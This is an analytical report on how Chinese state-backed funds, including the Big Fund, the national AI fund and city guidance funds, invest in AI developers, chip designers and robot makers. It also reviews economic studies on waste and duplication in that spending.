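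Beraja and colleagues argue that this performance is at odds with theories in which corruption, biased officials or waste drive the investments. That seems too strong. The result is evidence against the crudest version of the waste theory, in which the money goes to shell companies that never make anything. But a count of software products gives the same weight to a minor office app update as to a large language model, and it misses most of what a chip designer or robot maker produces. A firm that knows its investors count software may also register more of it.

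Selection is another problem. The comparison adjusts for a firm's age, province and starting output, but it can't adjust for what fund managers learned from meeting the founders. If managers picked firms that were about to grow anyway, the growth isn't evidence that the money helped. Firms backed by a fund from their own region had produced no more software beforehand than firms backed from elsewhere, but they produced more afterwards. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that local funds know things about firms that don't appear in the data. Local governments could also have helped those firms by giving them contracts.

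Most importantly, the study doesn't measure output per yuan, which is needed to judge whether the money was wasted. Beraja and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the investment and whether the investment works better than other policies. They also warn that officials' discretion creates a risk of corruption.

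### From subsidies to shares

Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, built a larger dataset that covers every industry and aims to include every venture deal in the country. They started with 336,757 transactions from Zero2IPO's database, running to the end of 2024, and filled gaps using company registrations and the fund industry association's records, which brought the total to 415,662 deals. They then traced the ownership of each investing fund upwards to find an ultimate owner with more than 25% of its equity or votes. If that owner was a government body, they counted the fund's deals as government deals.

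By this test, 107,109 of the deals, or 26%, were government deals. The share fell until about 2014, then rose to around 40% by the early 2020s. These are shares of the number of deals, not of the money invested. The 25% threshold is also crude, because a fund that is 26% state-owned counts in full while one at 24% may not count at all.

Government and private investors again favoured broadly the same industries, but government investors made a larger share of their deals in manufacturing, and private investors made more of theirs in services. Government investors also chose older companies with more registered capital. This is compatible with the finding that they back weaker AI firms, since both could describe an established factory with plenty of capital and hardly any software, which is probably not much like a frontier AI lab.

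Cheng and colleagues also tested Lan's argument that funds boomed because the 2014 Budget Law made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies. If he is right, the cities that had relied most on subsidies should have shifted most towards buying shares. The researchers measured each city's subsidies to industrial firms in 2011–2013 relative to its economy, then compared government deals across cities from 2009 to 2021. Before the law, deals had followed similar trends in heavily and lightly subsidising cities. Afterwards, each extra 1% of earlier subsidy went with 0.38% more government deals, so a city that had subsidised twice as heavily as another would see about 30% more deals than it otherwise would have. The effect was almost the same in manufacturing and services, so the law doesn't explain why government investors prefer manufacturing.

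Some of the rise in guidance fund investment after 2014 was a change in the form of support, as cities bought shares in companies they might once have subsidised. A chart of guidance fund investment leaves out the subsidies that shrank, so it exaggerates how fast total support grew.

### Chips, hardware and software

No one has traced state money separately into chips, data centres, models and applications, which makes compute harder to forecast. Tng and George come closest by breaking down investment by type of company, but they don't separate state investors from others. In their data for 2016 to 2023, about 47% of AI venture money went to software companies, 11% to computer hardware and 6% to semiconductors. The remaining third or so went to other types of company. One of the biggest deals since 2023 that they list as AI is a $1.5 billion (11 billion yuan) investment in Avatr, an electric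 car maker.

Investors have since moved towards hardware. In 2025 software companies raised about 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion), less than the year before, while investment in computer hardware tripled to 19 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) and investment in chips doubled to 12 billion yuan ($1.6 billion). Tng and George found that government-backed investors were unusually active in chips, given the sector's size, but they don't say how much of the money was the government's. The data have no category for building data centres, which developers mostly finance in other ways. Chip designers use investment to develop and sell chips, which may or may not give someone more compute a few years later.

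They also counted deals with government-linked investors, without tracing who was behind each fund, and found fewer than ten a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. Beraja and colleagues, using a looser definition of AI, found over 20,000 government investments in AI firms by 2023. The definition explains some of the difference, but much of it is probably because a venture fund backed by a city looks private until someone checks who its limited partners are.

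WireScreen traced the ownership of the five frontier developers upwards, from each company to its shareholders and the investors behind them. Moonshot's Beijing company has 13 direct shareholders, none of them a government body. But WireScreen found 18 government bodies behind the funds and partnerships among those shareholders, with a combined stake of 18.1%. The total comes from multiplying the stakes along each chain of ownership, so an investor with 30% of a fund that owns 10% of a company is counted as holding 3% of the company.

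Much of that 18.1% has little to do with AI policy. The largest part, 7.4%, belongs to the national pension fund. WireScreen lists guidance funds separately, at 3.6%. The state held smaller shares of Zhipu (4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University) and DeepSeek's Chinese company (0.28%). These percentages show ownership in August 2026, not the amounts invested. For Moonshot, they also leave out the holding company abroad, where foreign investors usually put their money.

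Small stakes like these are typical. Legal scholars Cheng and Lim examined company constitutions and contracts for *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025) and found that the state usually holds a minority stake in an AI firm. The state can still influence big decisions through board seats or special shares, while the founders run the business. Tracing the money therefore isn't enough to establish who decides how a company uses its chips.

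### Do private investors follow the state?

Of the 9,623 AI firms with government money, 4,115 also had private venture capital. In 71% of those, the government fund invested first. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors treat a government investment as a sign that a local firm is promising and well suited to the policy environment.

The details partly support this. Among firms that government funds had backed first, 53% later attracted private money. The chance was about 21 percentage points higher when a fund from the firm's own region had bought shares directly than when government money had come from elsewhere through another fund. If private investors cared only about the cash, the route shouldn't matter much. The effect was also larger for firms with little software to show, whose quality would be harder for outsiders to judge.

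Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern across all industries. After the Budget Law, cities that had subsidised more heavily gained private deals as well as government ones, by 0.35% for each extra 1% of earlier subsidy. This is evidence about the law and only indirectly about government investment. Other changes in those cities after 2014 could also have attracted private investors.

When investors follow the state, it doesn't necessarily mean the state chose well, because an investor who expects others to follow can make money on a company even if its products never sell. Wang sees the pattern as herding, with investors making "safe bets" on whatever Beijing has named as a priority. Her example is Unitree, a robot maker that was fairly obscure until the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in 2023. State-backed funds and private companies such as Meituan then together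 invested nearly 1 billion yuan ($147 million). More state funds and technology companies followed, and Unitree has since sought a stock market valuation of 42 billion yuan ($6.2 billion).

The 71% also covers only firms that had both kinds of investor. Those firms made up 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio but 27% of the private funds'. Nearly three-quarters of private AI investment therefore went to firms that had no government investor for private funds to follow.

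Among the frontier developers, private capital usually came before state capital. None of the five companies WireScreen examined began as a state company, and in the records it reviewed, state capital arrived later. DeepSeek's founder funded the lab from his hedge fund. Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three. China Daily reported that Meituan's venture arm led Moonshot's funding round in the spring of 2026, when Alibaba and Tencent were already shareholders. An academic quoted in the same article said that state-backed investors increasingly bring access to computing power and data as well as capital. If so, a small state stake could matter more for a developer's compute than the sum invested would suggest, and tracing share purchases would not reveal this.

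## What the national funds have disclosed buying

Public sources show which companies some central funds have bought into, and occasionally what they paid. The company registry that Beraja and colleagues searched shows that a fund has become a shareholder and whether the company's registered capital, the face value of its shares, has risen. It doesn't show the price. Prices come from stock-exchange filings, if a listed company is involved, or from journalists who have talked to the investors.

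A fund can pay far more for shares than their face value. In August 2026 the national AI fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan ($206 million) for shares in the Beijing company behind Kling, a video-generation model owned by the short-video company Kuaishou. The shares had a face value of 1,097,518 yuan, according to Kuaishou's Hong Kong filing, which National Business Daily's *快手：国家人工智能基金向北京可灵注入现金资本14亿元* (2026) summarises. The registry alone would have shown only a new shareholder and the face value of about a million yuan.

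### The Big Fund buys factories

The Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion ($29 billion) in its second, in 2019, and 344 billion in its third. About two-thirds of the first phase's investment went to chip manufacturers and roughly a sixth to chip designers. Most of the rest went to packaging and testing firms, and little went to equipment and materials. The second phase also favoured factories, including those of the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Few of the chip designers funded in either phase make AI accelerators.

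The third phase invests largely through its own funds, including the national AI fund. Two larger ones, registered at the end of 2024, are Huaxin Dingxin, with about 93 billion yuan ($12.7 billion), and Guotou Jixin, with about 71 billion yuan ($9.7 billion). Both are for the chip industry, and the sums are commitments.

The Big Fund matters for AI mostly through its investments in factories, rather than its stakes in accelerator designers. American export controls stop Huawei and several other Chinese designers from having their best chips made at TSMC, so they depend on Chinese factories, especially those of SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker. An accelerator also needs very fast memory beside it, so a memory factory can matter as much as a designer. If factories are short of capacity, giving designers another 10 billion yuan mostly adds to the backlog of orders.

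Factory investments take years to affect the supply of chips, however, and some of the Big Fund's biggest transactions don't add capacity. In June 2026 the fund became SMIC's third-largest shareholder, as Cao (2026) reported for the South China Morning Post. SMIC issued 547 million new shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan ($6 billion), to the Big Fund and four other investors in exchange for their combined 49% stake in SMNC, a Beijing subsidiary that SMIC already ran.

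The deal brought SMIC no new cash or machines, because the investors exchanged their shares in its subsidiary, SMNC, for shares in SMIC. Cao presents the deal as a sign that Beijing still relies on the Big Fund to finance the expansion of the chip industry, but the fund had provided its financing earlier, when it bought into SMNC. The fund now holds shares in a listed company, which are easier to sell, and it could use the proceeds for new investments. The 40.6 billion yuan is not a measure of state spending on chips in 2026, because the deal involved no new cash and part of that sum belongs to the other four investors. SMNC's focus on "12-inch" wafers doesn't mean that it makes advanced chips, since factories use silicon discs of that width for old designs as well as new ones.

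### The national AI fund's holdings

An industry ministry official said at a conference in Shenzhen that the AI fund can invest throughout the AI supply chain, in computing power, algorithms, data and applications (Cao, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*). The official singled out "embodied AI", which mostly means robots. A state-backed company, Guozhi Investment, manages the fund.

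In October 2026 another ministry official told reporters that the fund had invested in a number of good projects, without listing them. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) counted three disclosed direct investments, all in well-known model developers:

- about 0.98 billion yuan ($145 million) in DeepSeek's first outside funding round;
- an unknown amount in the F round of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, at a valuation of $35 billion (about 235 billion yuan);
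- the 1.4 billion yuan in Kling, for about 1.14% of the company.

The two known sums total 2.4 billion yuan ($350 million), or 4% of the fund. A longer list appears in *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), by 战投观察, a Chinese commentator on strategic investment. It covers about 16 holdings and about 5.4 billion yuan ($810 million) of traceable investment in the fund's first 21 months, or 9% of its capital. The source for ten of the holdings is the company registry.

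The Kling figures in this tally match Kuaishou's filing, and the 0.28% stake in DeepSeek matches the one WireScreen found, but about 3 billion yuan of the total has no such support. The tally also lists the AI fund as leading Moonshot's round, whereas Caixin reports only that it took part. In July, Bianews (2026) reported new shareholders in Moonshot's Beijing company, naming a vehicle of the national pension fund but not the AI fund. The AI fund could have joined later, invested through another entity or been among the shareholders Bianews left out.

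The remaining holdings include 8.95% of the cybersecurity company Chaitin, 3.81% of the robot maker Deep Robotics and 0.8% of iFlytek, a listed company best known for speech recognition. Other registry reports show investments in smaller companies. National Business Daily reported that in July the fund became a shareholder in the chip designer Aijie Kexin, whose registered capital rose from about 5.28 to 5.41 million yuan. If the fund bought only new shares, it holds at most 2.4%. In November it was among several new shareholders in Shenzhen's Shiyuan Technology, according to a report on Sina. The new shares make up about 15% of that company, but the report doesn't give each buyer's share. Neither investment's price is public.

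战投观察 says the AI fund has the purest remit of the funds it compared and has been the slowest to invest. The second judgement may be unfair. Investing evenly over its 13-year life, the fund would have spent about 8 billion yuan in its first 21 months. The traceable 5.4 billion is two-thirds of that, and it excludes any deals with undisclosed prices. Funds normally invest in their early years, so this one does look a little slow, but treating the 9% as the share of a budget that the state has managed to spend would be misleading.

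### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, when it raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in June and 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October. These rounds are the best documented case of Chinese state money going to a frontier developer.

For the June round, *DeepSeek或已敲定500亿元首轮融资；星海图联合凯辉基金发起创业伙伴计划* (Ke, 2026) relays a list of contributions that reporters gathered from investment firms. Adding the AI fund's share brings the list to almost exactly the 51 billion yuan total given in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (Zheng, 2026). The October figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) repeats them in more detail.

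| Investor | June 2026, billion yuan | October 2026, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, the founder | 20 | None reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and associates | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI fund | 0.98 | 1 |
| Other state investors | None reported | About 27 |
| Everyone else | About 12 | About 50 |
| Total | About 51 | 105.5 |

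The AI fund supplied 2% of the June round, or 3% excluding founder Liang's own money. Liang put in twenty times as much as the fund, Tencent ten times and CATL five times. But during the talks, the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China's 'Big Fund' leads investment talks* had cited four sources who said the Big Fund was seeking to lead the round.

The state's role in funding DeepSeek looked minor in June, but state investors supplied about 27% of the October round, or roughly 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion). That is 19% of the two rounds combined. The AI fund contributed only 2 billion yuan of this. The rest came from state companies, including the telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities, which each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. In a single month, these state companies invested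 about five times as much in DeepSeek as can be traced to the AI fund across its entire portfolio up to then.

Registry records support the larger sums. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that Tencent and CATL's funds each contributed about 9.6% of the October round, and that China Mobile and a Citic entity each contributed about 7.7%. On 105.5 billion yuan, that is about 10 billion each for Tencent and CATL's funds and 8 billion each for China Mobile and the Citic entity, as The Information had reported.

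Both percentages could still be too low, because they count only investors that are openly state-owned. The 27% leaves out SMIC and CXMT, which Eastmoney lists as industrial investors even though the Big Fund has money in both. The June figure of 2% leaves out venture firms such as Monolith and IDG, which may have state limited partners, as most yuan funds now do.

According to TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), the money DeepSeek raised in June was mainly for computing infrastructure, hiring and model development. The Information's sources said that DeepSeek doubled its second round partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive. This money is therefore tied much more directly to frontier compute than a typical guidance fund investment is. But some of the increase went to cover higher prices, so a budget can grow faster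 than the computing it pays for.

### What a small stake buys

DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan ($52 billion) after the June round, and 0.28% of that is 0.98 billion yuan. The AI fund seems to have paid the same price per share as the other investors but got better terms. Everyone else had to invest through a partnership that Liang controls, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek itself, kept its votes and can sell at any time, according to a Reuters story in Hong Kong's The Standard that cites The Information. Reuters could not confirm this at the time. Zheng's November article gives the same account of the votes and adds that investors in the October round have none either. It is unclear whether the AI fund's second billion went through the partnership or directly into the company.

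A 0.28% stake carries too few votes to decide anything by itself. The access to information that comes with being a direct shareholder is probably more useful. Chinese law lets any shareholder in a limited liability company, however small the stake, read its financial reports and ask to inspect its accounting books. DeepSeek's books would show what it spends on chips and rented computing. A partner in Liang's vehicle has a claim on the partnership but no such right over DeepSeek. The government has other ways to question an AI company, so the stake may make getting information more convenient without adding much to the government's power.

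Some small stakes come with explicit control rights. In 2021 a company part-owned by the China Internet Investment Fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Nothing in the reporting on DeepSeek suggests that the AI fund has a board seat there.

In the Kling deal, the AI fund instead protected its money with a buy-back right, according to Kuaishou's filing. The filing gives the same right to a Thai-owned investor that joined on the same day. Such clauses usually let an investor return its shares for cash if the company misses a target, often a deadline for going public. This makes the investment a bit like a loan for the company, which may have to keep some cash in reserve.

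State shareholders may also bring access to computing power. China Mobile and China Telecom run large data centres, and as investors they have a reason to offer DeepSeek capacity. However, no public document shows that DeepSeek received computing power in exchange for shares.

### The internet regulator's fund and China Mobile's fund

The China Internet Investment Fund is much older than the AI fund. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates China's internet, set it up with the finance ministry in January 2017 and planned for 100 billion yuan ($14.5 billion). By October 2026 investors had paid in 30.1 billion yuan ($4.5 billion), according to a tally by 战投观察 that doesn't cite a filing for the figure. If that figure is right, the fund received less than a third of its target in almost ten years.

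Even so, this fund has done more for Chinese accelerator design than the AI fund has so far. At least 36 of its 100 companies work on AI, and 战投观察 classifies 13 of those as AI computing chip companies, including Kunlunxin, MetaX and Eswin Computing. The category is a little broad, because it also includes SiliconFlow, which sells access to models running on other companies' chips. Six more develop models, including the fairly well-known ModelBest and Shengshu, but none is among the five frontier developers that WireScreen studied.

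The fund has also had time to sell some of its holdings, as 36 of its companies have listed on a stock exchange. In July 2018 it led a 600 million yuan ($90 million) funding round in the speech-technology company Unisound, which listed in Hong Kong seven years later. If the national AI fund's investments take as long to list, nobody will be able to judge its returns until the 2030s.

China Mobile's fund dates from 2022 and has 26 billion yuan ($3.9 billion). It has invested in 58 projects, of which 战投观察 counts about 43 as AI, including robotics companies and nine quantum companies. Quantum computers won't train language models any time soon, so the often-repeated figure of "74% in AI" is too high. China Mobile tends to invest in companies whose products it can use. In April 2025 it presented a "joint fleet" of 21 AI companies, all from the fund's portfolio. It put six of them in a computing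 group, including the accelerator designer Moore Threads and two quantum companies.

China Mobile's 8 billion yuan investment in DeepSeek equals almost a third of this fund's size. The fund's holdings would therefore be a poor guide to the company's AI spending, even without counting what it spends on data centres.

The central funds often buy the same companies. The AI fund, the internet fund and China Mobile's fund all hold Galbot, a maker of humanoid robots, and the last two also hold Unitree. Counting each fund's AI holdings separately would therefore make state support look broader than it is.

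### City funds and accelerator designers

Cities have backed several of the accelerator designers that the Big Fund passed over. Shanghai is the clearest case. Wallstreetcn's *Behind this wave of AI companies going public* (2026) traces Shanghai state capital to four companies that listed around the start of 2026: the model developer MiniMax and the chip designers MetaX, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX. According to the article, the city's funds invested in the two years before the listings, when many other investors were staying away. If so, public money may have kept some designers going that would otherwise have run short, a stronger effect than joining a funding round that already had plenty of willing investors. However, Wallstreetcn is sympathetic to the city, and an article about successful listings would leave out designers that failed.

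Purchases by Beijing's city AI fund appear individually in the registry. Securities Times' *北京AI产投基金入股3D算力芯片研发商算苗科技* reports that the fund took a stake in Suanmiao, which develops computing chips with stacked layers. In November 2026 the fund also bought into a company registered to do business in AI and quantum computing, according to Securities Times' *北京AI产投基金入股量子涌现 后者含AI及量子计算业务* (2026). That company was six months old. Officials say they want state funds to make early investments like this, but such investments can't affect the supply of compute for years.

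Guangzhou's AI fund has a larger target but less to show so far. *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* (Song, 2026) reports that the city launched the fund in April 2026 with a target of 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion). The city will contribute at most 35% of the money, and the city and its districts together at most 40%, or 8 billion yuan. The first three sub-funds will have between 0.5 and 3 billion yuan each, so together they will hold at most 9 billion, less than half the target.

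The fund also has to earn at least 4% a year, and it aims to make Guangzhou a centre for "vertical" models, which are designed for a particular industry such as medicine or manufacturing. Companies that make these models usually adapt one that someone else has trained, as 01.AI now does, so the fund could meet both goals without paying for any frontier training.

Guangzhou's state-owned companies already run more than 500 funds. Nearly 200 of them, with a combined total of over 160 billion yuan ($23.4 billion), list AI as one of their main areas. Song names three companies they have backed: Cambricon, which designs AI accelerators; Unisoc, which is best known for phone chips; and CanSemi, a local chip factory. The amounts invested are not public, and a fund that lists AI as a main area could put half its money into AI or very little.

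These portfolios suggest a rough division of labour. The Big Fund pays for factories, while cities and the internet regulator's fund invest in many of the chip designers that need them. The designers' investors can't fix a shortage of manufacturing capacity. A consultant told Cao that SMIC bought out its partners in Beijing to deal with such a shortage.

### What the records miss

Private companies don't have to announce who invested in them or how much those investors paid. Registry entries can appear weeks after a deal; DeepSeek's October investors, for example, didn't appear until November. An investment in an offshore holding company may never appear in the registry. So the AI fund has probably spent more than the traceable 5.4 billion yuan, though nobody outside the fund can tell how much more.

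Indirect stakes are even easier to miss. The registry now lists a single partnership as the owner of 17.3% of DeepSeek, and the partnership's 31 partners appear only in its own entry. Some of those partners are funds with further investors. Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, provided the first official confirmation of the June round's size. It had to report that one of its subsidiaries had invested in a private equity fund that had invested in DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) used that filing for the valuation. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai, according to Zheng, and its prospectus should remove much of this guesswork.

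A fund can also buy shares from an existing shareholder, in which case the seller gets the money and the company gets nothing to spend on chips. If the registry shows that a company's registered capital rose when a fund became a shareholder, the company issued new shares and probably received cash for them. Registered capital rose at Aijie Kexin, Shiyuan and DeepSeek, and Kuaishou's filing describes the Kling investment as a cash injection. But a company can also issue new shares in a swap, as SMIC did with 547 million shares, without receiving cash. And if a company issues new shares on the same day that a fund buys in, the registry doesn't show whether the fund bought those or existing ones. Most of the AI fund's other reported holdings, including its 0.8% of iFlytek, are given only as percentages, which don't show whether the company received any money.

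## Statistical studies of waste and duplication

A list of what the state's funds bought doesn't show whether they spent the money well. Economists call spending wasteful if the same money would have yielded more elsewhere. So investing in a profitable company can be wasteful if a better one went unfunded, and a sensible investment can lose money without being wasteful. Duplication means many places paying for the same thing, such as thirty cities each backing a robot maker.

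Some duplication is useful. In early 2023 nobody knew which Chinese company would build the best language model, and backing ten of them was a reasonable way to find out. Investors probably learned very little from backing the hundredth. Duplication is much easier to measure than waste, because researchers can count companies or policy documents, whereas measuring waste requires estimating how the money would otherwise have been used.

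### Why local governments back the same industries

Wang interviewed private investors, financial advisers, start-up employees and former employees of state companies in China. In her account, local officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer investments that will show progress before their next review. Many also require companies to put money back into the local economy, a condition called *fantou* (返投, "reinvestment"). 01.AI's promise to build a base in Linping looks like an example. To meet these conditions, companies often fund visible short-term projects rather than longer-term work.

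Buy-back clauses like the one in the Kling deal add to the pressure. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include one, and that the founder is personally liable about two-thirds of the time. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to demand a buy-back once a company misses its target, so those who might have waited have a reason to act now. A fund with a 20-year life may in practice seek its return within three to five years. The State Council devoted its first document of 2025 to making the funds more patient, which The Diplomat (2025) interprets as partly an admission of their shortcomings.

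Wang's account of the effects of rotation and reinvestment rules relies heavily on anonymous interviews. The 80% figure is a share of deals, but it covers both private and state investors, so buy-back clauses alone can't explain why state money would do worse than private money.

*Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) has better data on the rotation of local officials and on how closely cities follow Beijing. It draws on 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022, of which language models identified about 770,000 that set industrial policy. A city tended to support the same industries from one year to the next, but less so when its mayor or party secretary changed. New leaders often brought in policies from the city they had run before. This confirms that rotation changes what a city funds, but not that it makes officials prefer quick results.

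Promotion rules seem to have changed as well. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies of all kinds between 2004 and 2020. Before 2013, officials who pioneered new policies tended to win promotion. Afterwards, promotion tended to go to those who most actively carried out central policies, and the share of top-down policies in local governments' programmes rose by 40%. Fang and colleagues found the same turning point in industrial policy. The industries that cities targeted had little relationship to the central government's targets before 2013, but have had a clear one since. Cities also follow their province's choices, and they follow both levels of government more closely if they are poorer or have more leaders competing for promotion.

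Luo and colleagues found, however, that officials competing for the same promotion were reluctant to adopt each other's policies, because doing so would make a rival look good. Much of the similarity between cities may therefore come from cities copying higher levels of government rather than each other.

### What copying costs

Luo and colleagues measured how well an industry suited a city by comparing its share of investment in the city with its national share over the ten years before the policy. If robotics had received 6% of a city's investment and 2% nationally, the city would score 3 for robotics. They based a second score on the strength of local suppliers. On these measures, the industries that cities promoted at the central government's urging were 18 to 22% less suitable than those they chose without it. The gap was just as large among policies that offered cash subsidies, so officials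 issuing documents to please Beijing can't be the whole explanation.

Policies worked considerably better in cities suited to them. A city that scored one standard deviation higher on the investment measure got about 29% more industrial output and 19% more patents after adopting a policy. The paper's example of a bad fit is wind power. After 2013, central directives pushed wind farms into Hunan and Hubei, which have little wind.

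A low score does not always mean a mistake, since a government may want to build an industry where none exists or may want one for national security. Luo and colleagues leave a full assessment of such aims to later work. Their data also end in 2020, before the boom in language models.

Fang and colleagues examined what happens to cities that join in late. For each industry, they ranked about 330 cities by when they first supported it, with the rank running from near 0 for the first city to 1 for the last. They then estimated the gain from a policy as

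gain = a + b × rank,

where *a* is roughly the gain for the earliest city and *b* shows how the gain changes for later ones. For firms' revenue and profit, *a* was positive and *b* negative, and firms in the last cities to join gained little or even lost. Late cities attracted almost as many new firms as early ones, but the new firms had less capital.

Fang and colleagues suggest two explanations. The market may have too many firms by the time late cities join, in which case even a well-run robotics programme in the fortieth city would disappoint. Or late cities may run their programmes badly, choosing industries that don't suit them and relying on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. A third possibility is that the industry has passed its peak by then. The city-level estimates adjust for years that were bad for every industry, but not for a downturn in a single one. Fang and colleagues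 describe all these results as descriptive, not causal. Their data count documents rather than yuan, so a policy that launches a billion-yuan fund has the same weight as one that offers a tax deduction.

### Subsidies and productivity

The best-known evidence of waste concerns cash subsidies. Since 2007, companies listed on China's stock exchanges have had to disclose the direct subsidies they receive. *Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) used these disclosures to compare subsidies with each firm's productivity, or how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Total disclosed subsidies rose from about 28 billion yuan ($4 billion) in 2007 to about 200 billion yuan ($29 billion) in 2018, at the paper's fixed rate of 7 yuan to the dollar.

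Less productive firms received more in subsidies, and firms' productivity grew more slowly afterwards. Subsidies labelled as support for research or new equipment did no better. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy, but SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* reports that it later fell, possibly because firms had manipulated their numbers to qualify.

Low productivity growth doesn't mean the subsidies failed if officials were paying to protect jobs. Governments may also subsidise firms because those firms are already in decline, which would make subsidies look harmful even if they helped. Branstetter and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is largely descriptive and covers only one of the many ways the state supports companies.

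The most recent estimate for the whole economy is in an International Monetary Fund working paper. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimates that cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land for favoured sectors cost about 4% of GDP a year. On China's 2024 GDP of roughly 135 trillion yuan, that would be about 5.4 trillion yuan ($750 billion). Guidance funds, which make equity investments not counted in that estimate, committed 229.9 billion yuan that year, so they are a small part of Chinese industrial policy.

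A subsidy moves money from taxpayers to a company, which may use it well, so the 4% is not all waste. The economy loses when labour and capital end up in the wrong firms. Using a model of this loss, Garcia-Macia and colleagues estimate that industrial policies, including trade and regulatory barriers, lower China's overall productivity by about 1.2%. That figure is an average for the entire economy and does not measure the effect on AI specifically.

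The poor record of subsidies may not apply to guidance funds either, because their managers choose between companies. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of Fang and colleagues' research, reports that equity investment and research support were associated with higher productivity, while policy tools that encouraged many new firms to enter were associated with lower productivity. The result for research support conflicts with that of Branstetter and colleagues, perhaps because they studied only listed firms.

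*Can government-guided funds promote innovation output in strategic emerging enterprises?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) also found a positive association between guidance fund investment and innovation, among 731 listed companies between 2010 and 2023. But more reported innovation doesn't necessarily mean higher productivity. Branstetter and colleagues cite research on a Chinese tax break for R&D, which found that a substantial part of the R&D firms reported was other spending relabeled as R&D.

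### Do good fund managers avoid state money?

Even a well-designed fund will do badly if the best managers refuse to work with it. *Investing with the Government* (Colonnelli, Li and Liu, 2023) reports a late 2019 experiment on which investors Chinese fund managers prefer. Each of 688 managers rated 20 fictional investors from 1 to 10 by how much they would like to work with each one. The researchers randomly varied the investors' profiles, including whether they had government ties. Managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

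Government ties lowered the rating by 0.11 points on average. Ties to the central government lowered it by 0.33 points and provincial ties by 0.11, while local ties had no clear effect. Only privately owned managers gave lower ratings for government ties, and the effect was strongest among the best performers. In follow-up surveys, managers mainly complained of political interference in investment decisions.

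Colonnelli and colleagues find that managers rated investors with government ties 0.11 points lower, which is only about a twentieth of the typical spread in ratings. The average rating was 6.4. They calculate that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million (a little under 500 million yuan) to avoid such an investor. This sum makes the effect sound larger than it is, because ratings also rose very little for investors with a lot more money.

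The result for local governments is surprising, given the many complaints about reinvestment rules. Colonnelli and colleagues point out that local governments can also help a young company with permits and tax benefits, which may make up for the conditions they impose.

In the researchers' data for 2015 to 2019, government-owned managers had lower returns than private ones, and state investors disproportionately chose government-owned managers. This could plausibly reduce the returns on state money. Government-owned managers now handle about 70% of the industry's money, so the problem may have grown. But the experiment predates the retreat of private investors, so managers who could be selective about investors in 2019 may have had few other offers by 2025.

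In a parallel survey of 312 investors, by contrast, already having government investors raised a manager's rating by 0.65 points, more than any other characteristic. This supports Beraja and colleagues' suggestion that state money attracts private money.

A study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, described on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), found that government venture funds increased early-stage venture investment but reduced start-up activity overall, as capital went to favoured industries and left others short. Cheng and colleagues found that private venture deals rose in the cities that turned most to government funds. These findings can both be true, because most new businesses never raise venture capital. The loss of such businesses harms China's economy, but for someone forecasting AI, the first study's finding also suggests that state funds do move resources into the industries they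 favour.

None of these studies separates AI or chips from other industries. Beraja and colleagues did study AI, but they didn't measure output per yuan. The case that China wastes money on AI in particular therefore relies more on counts of similar companies and on officials' statements.

### Models, robots and the warnings of 2025

China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, according to Wang, and people there called the competition among them the "Hundred Model War". Fu (2025) reports in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* that in November 2023 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called the repeated development of such models "a tremendous waste of social resources". Li had an interest in saying so, since Baidu had its own model and would have benefited from fewer rivals.

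China's 130 models are weak evidence of state waste. Wang puts them at roughly 40% of the world's total, so other countries had nearly 200. ChatGPT set off the rush to build models, and many of the most prominent entrants were private companies spending their own money, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

Humanoid robots are a better example of companies and cities following a central signal. After the industry ministry issued guidelines in November 2023, provinces and cities issued their own plans and set up funds, and within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups working on robots and other "embodied" AI raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in 610 funding rounds, an average of 82 million yuan ($11 million) a round. That is a lot for a robot prototype but very little compared with what frontier AI developers raise.

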